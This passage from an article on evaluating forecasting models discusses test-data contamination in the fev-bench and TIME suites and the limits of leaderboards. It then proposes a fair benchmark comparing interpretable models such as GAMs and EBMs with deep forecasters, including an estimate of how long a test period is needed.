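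Meyer and colleagues would not consider this sufficient. They regard hourly and daily versions of one series as dependent, whereas Fev-bench counts a task as clean even if the model trained on the same series at a different frequency. Disclosure also does not address related series from the same period. Meyer and colleagues want test data that no developer could have obtained and that is all later than the last date in any model's training data. TIME does not guarantee this either, because many of its datasets came from public sources.

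Moretti and colleagues agree that better data and fair tuning are necessary, and that competitions have driven progress, but they think a ranking of complete models cannot show why one of them wins. When they removed the attention across series from iTransformer, its main innovation, the error stayed about the same on three datasets and fell by 7% on the fourth. They propose that every paper publish a short card listing the model's inputs, preprocessing and shared weights. Hyndman advises organisations to ignore leaderboards and test the candidates on their own data with a rolling origin, because an average over many fields can hide poor results in the one that matters to them.

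The new suites are much better for choosing between foundation models than for measuring how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. In TIME, the only interpretable model compared with the 12 networks is the seasonal naive forecast. In fev-bench, the interpretable models are automatic methods run on a shortened history.

### A fair test of the trade-off

Day-ahead demand for a whole country would be a good first task, followed by electricity prices and the sales of single products. For each task, the organisers would fix the following rules before anyone makes a forecast:

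- The test period starts after the last date in any model's pretraining data and lasts at least a year. Every model forecasts from the same cut-off dates, if possible before the outcomes exist.
- The interpretable entrants include a regression with ARIMA errors, a LASSO regression with many lags, a spline GAM with lagged inputs and an EBM. A limit on their size, such as 20 curves and ten heat maps, keeps out models that nobody could read.
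- The deep entrants include foundation models that accept covariates and networks trained for the task.
- All entrants can use the same history and the same covariates, in the versions available at the time. Where there are many series, both sides may learn from all of them.
- People who know each type of model well set it up, with the same number of tuning trials. Both sides update their models equally often and average the same number of fitted versions.
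- The intended use determines the level of detail and the error measure. Each model then submits the forecast that suits the measure, a median for absolute errors or a mean for squared ones.

The organisers would report the accuracy gap for each task with a confidence interval. They would then repeat the test without covariates, without averaging and without updating, to show which part of the gap comes from the form of the model.

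Longer tests can detect smaller differences between models. Suppose the daily difference between two models' errors has a standard deviation of 30% of the average error, and that days are independent. After 28 days, the length of the M5 test, the 95% interval around the measured gap is ±11 percentage points. After a year it is ±3 points, though somewhat wider in practice because neighbouring days resemble each other. A year is therefore enough to confirm a gap of 10%. Establishing that a GAM comes within 1% of a network would take about nine years of data, or a year of data from each of about nine countries whose errors are largely unrelated.
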